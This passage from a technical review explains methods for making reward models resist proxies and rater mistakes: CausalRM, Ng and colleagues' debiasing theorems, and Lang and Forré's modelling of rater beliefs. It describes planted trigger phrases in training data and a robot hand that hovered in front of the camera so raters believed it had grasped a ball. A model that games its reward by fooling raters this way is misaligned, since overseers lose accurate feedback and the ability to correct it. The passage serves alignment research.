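CausalRM does not require anyone to name the proxies beforehand. It correctly predicted 72.3% of human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 70.6% for a standard reward model, and 62.3% against 59.7% on dialogue data from other sources. A policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of mathematics problems from the same sources as its training data, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with the standard model.

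The largest difference between the standard reward model and CausalRM came from a planted proxy. Yang and colleagues inserted "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, and trained reward models on the altered data. In the test data, they added the phrase equally often to both kinds of answer. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model's accuracy dropped by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

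It is not clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase. A rule that picked whichever answer had the phrase, and guessed when both or neither did, would match 80% of the altered training labels, more than either reward model achieved on clean data. The main loss therefore favors putting the phrase in the part that determines the score. The adversarial loss does too, because it removes from the second part anything that predicts the raters' choices. The phrase also takes little information to represent, so the limit on information should not exclude it. The result is encouraging, but these losses do not distinguish the concept the overseer intended from a correlate that predicts the labels well. For the same reason, they would not filter out rater errors that are regular enough to predict.

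Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, offer proofs for two situations. In the first, the developer has a measurement S of the proxy, such as an answer's length or the presence of a certain phrase. The theorem assumes that:

- a set of hidden variables produces each text, and the text determines their values;
- some of these variables are statistically independent of S, and those are the ones worth keeping;
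- a change in S affects the other variables strongly enough to alter the probability of any event that depends on them.

If a learner models this process correctly, it can recover all the information in the independent variables and none in the other variables. A reward model trained on that information cannot respond to S.

The independence assumption is severe because proxies are usually correlated with the intended concept in the data. If 70% of correct answers are long and only 30% of wrong ones are, correctness is not independent of length, so by the theorem's definition a learner should discard both. The guarantee fits best when the concept is independent of S, which is also when S would mislead a reward model least.

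The second theorem relies on differences between raters and does not require measuring the proxy. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. The theorem keeps only accuracy and clarity, because both raters respond to them. It assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, that the data contain enough variety in both texts and raters, that every rater responds to every intended property, and that no irrelevant property influences all of them. Ng and colleagues note that the last two assumptions are necessary. If every rater is impressed by polish, a method based on what raters have in common cannot distinguish polish from an intended property, and will keep it.

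Their experiments cover only the first situation. In one experiment, "Yes, you are right." tended to appear with correct answers in the training data. In the other, shoe reviews that mentioned colour were positive and those that mentioned size were negative. The researchers varied these patterns in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy. The new method's lowest accuracy was 63% in the first experiment and 60% in the second, compared with 47% and 31% for an ordinary reward model. The ordinary model did worse than guessing, which shows that it relied heavily on the planted proxy. The new method did better than guessing but got about two in five comparisons wrong in the hardest conditions. The networks were small and old by current standards, so a larger model might do better.

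### Modelling what the rater believed

If raters approve something because they are mistaken about what happened, a developer who knows what they believed can treat the approval as applying to what they thought happened. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered between the ball and the camera, and raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. An ordinary reward model learns from those labels that hovering is good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes recording that the raters believed they saw a grasp and concluding that grasping is good.

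In one theory, a person judges behaviour by its features, each of which has a fixed value to that person. Suppose a grasp is worth 5 and each minute taken is worth −1. In one video, a robot hand hovers for a minute without grasping the ball, but the rater believes it has grasped it and gives feedback of 5 − 1 = 4. In another, the hand is obviously nowhere near the ball after a minute, and the feedback is −1. A developer who knows what the rater believed in each case can infer the value of a minute from the second video, and then the value of a grasp from the first. Since the first video contains no grasp, the developer can correct its value from 4 to −1 and train the policy on the corrected figure.

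Lang, Foote and colleagues modeled the rater as assigning a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic and instead model the rater's beliefs about a limited number of features. They also work out when the correction succeeds. The feedback determines the true value of every run if the features of every actual run can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in various videos. It cannot determine the value of a feature that never enters the raters' beliefs. For example, if the hand scratches the table in a place the camera doesn't show, and no rater ever considers the possibility, their feedback is the same whether a scratch is harmless or terrible.

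A wrong model of the rater's beliefs can make matters worse. Suppose the rater notices that the hand is only hovering and gives −1. A developer who assumes the rater was fooled will think an apparent grasp earned −1, and infer that grasping is worth nothing. Small mistakes can also have large effects if the videos are too similar. Suppose two videos each last a minute, and a rater who is certain of a grasp in the first and 80% confident of one in the second gives them 4 and 3. A developer who assumes 90% confidence in the second video will calculate that a grasp is worth 10 and a minute costs 6.

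Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to describe human beliefs exactly, but they prove that a developer can use a broader belief model instead, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If the feedback determines the value of every run under the broader model, those values are correct. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model, because it may be possible to calculate the features people think in from these. The proposal is theoretical, and they did not test it on real feedback. A broader model is more likely to include what the rater believed, but it also contains more features whose values the feedback has to determine.

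The correction applies directly to the rater's judgement, which most of the other methods leave unchanged, but it requires more knowledge than any of them. The developer must know both what the rater believed about each video and what happened in it. The simulator records whether the robot hand's fingers closed on the ball, but the rater and the developer may both be unable to tell whether a long mathematical proof is correct.
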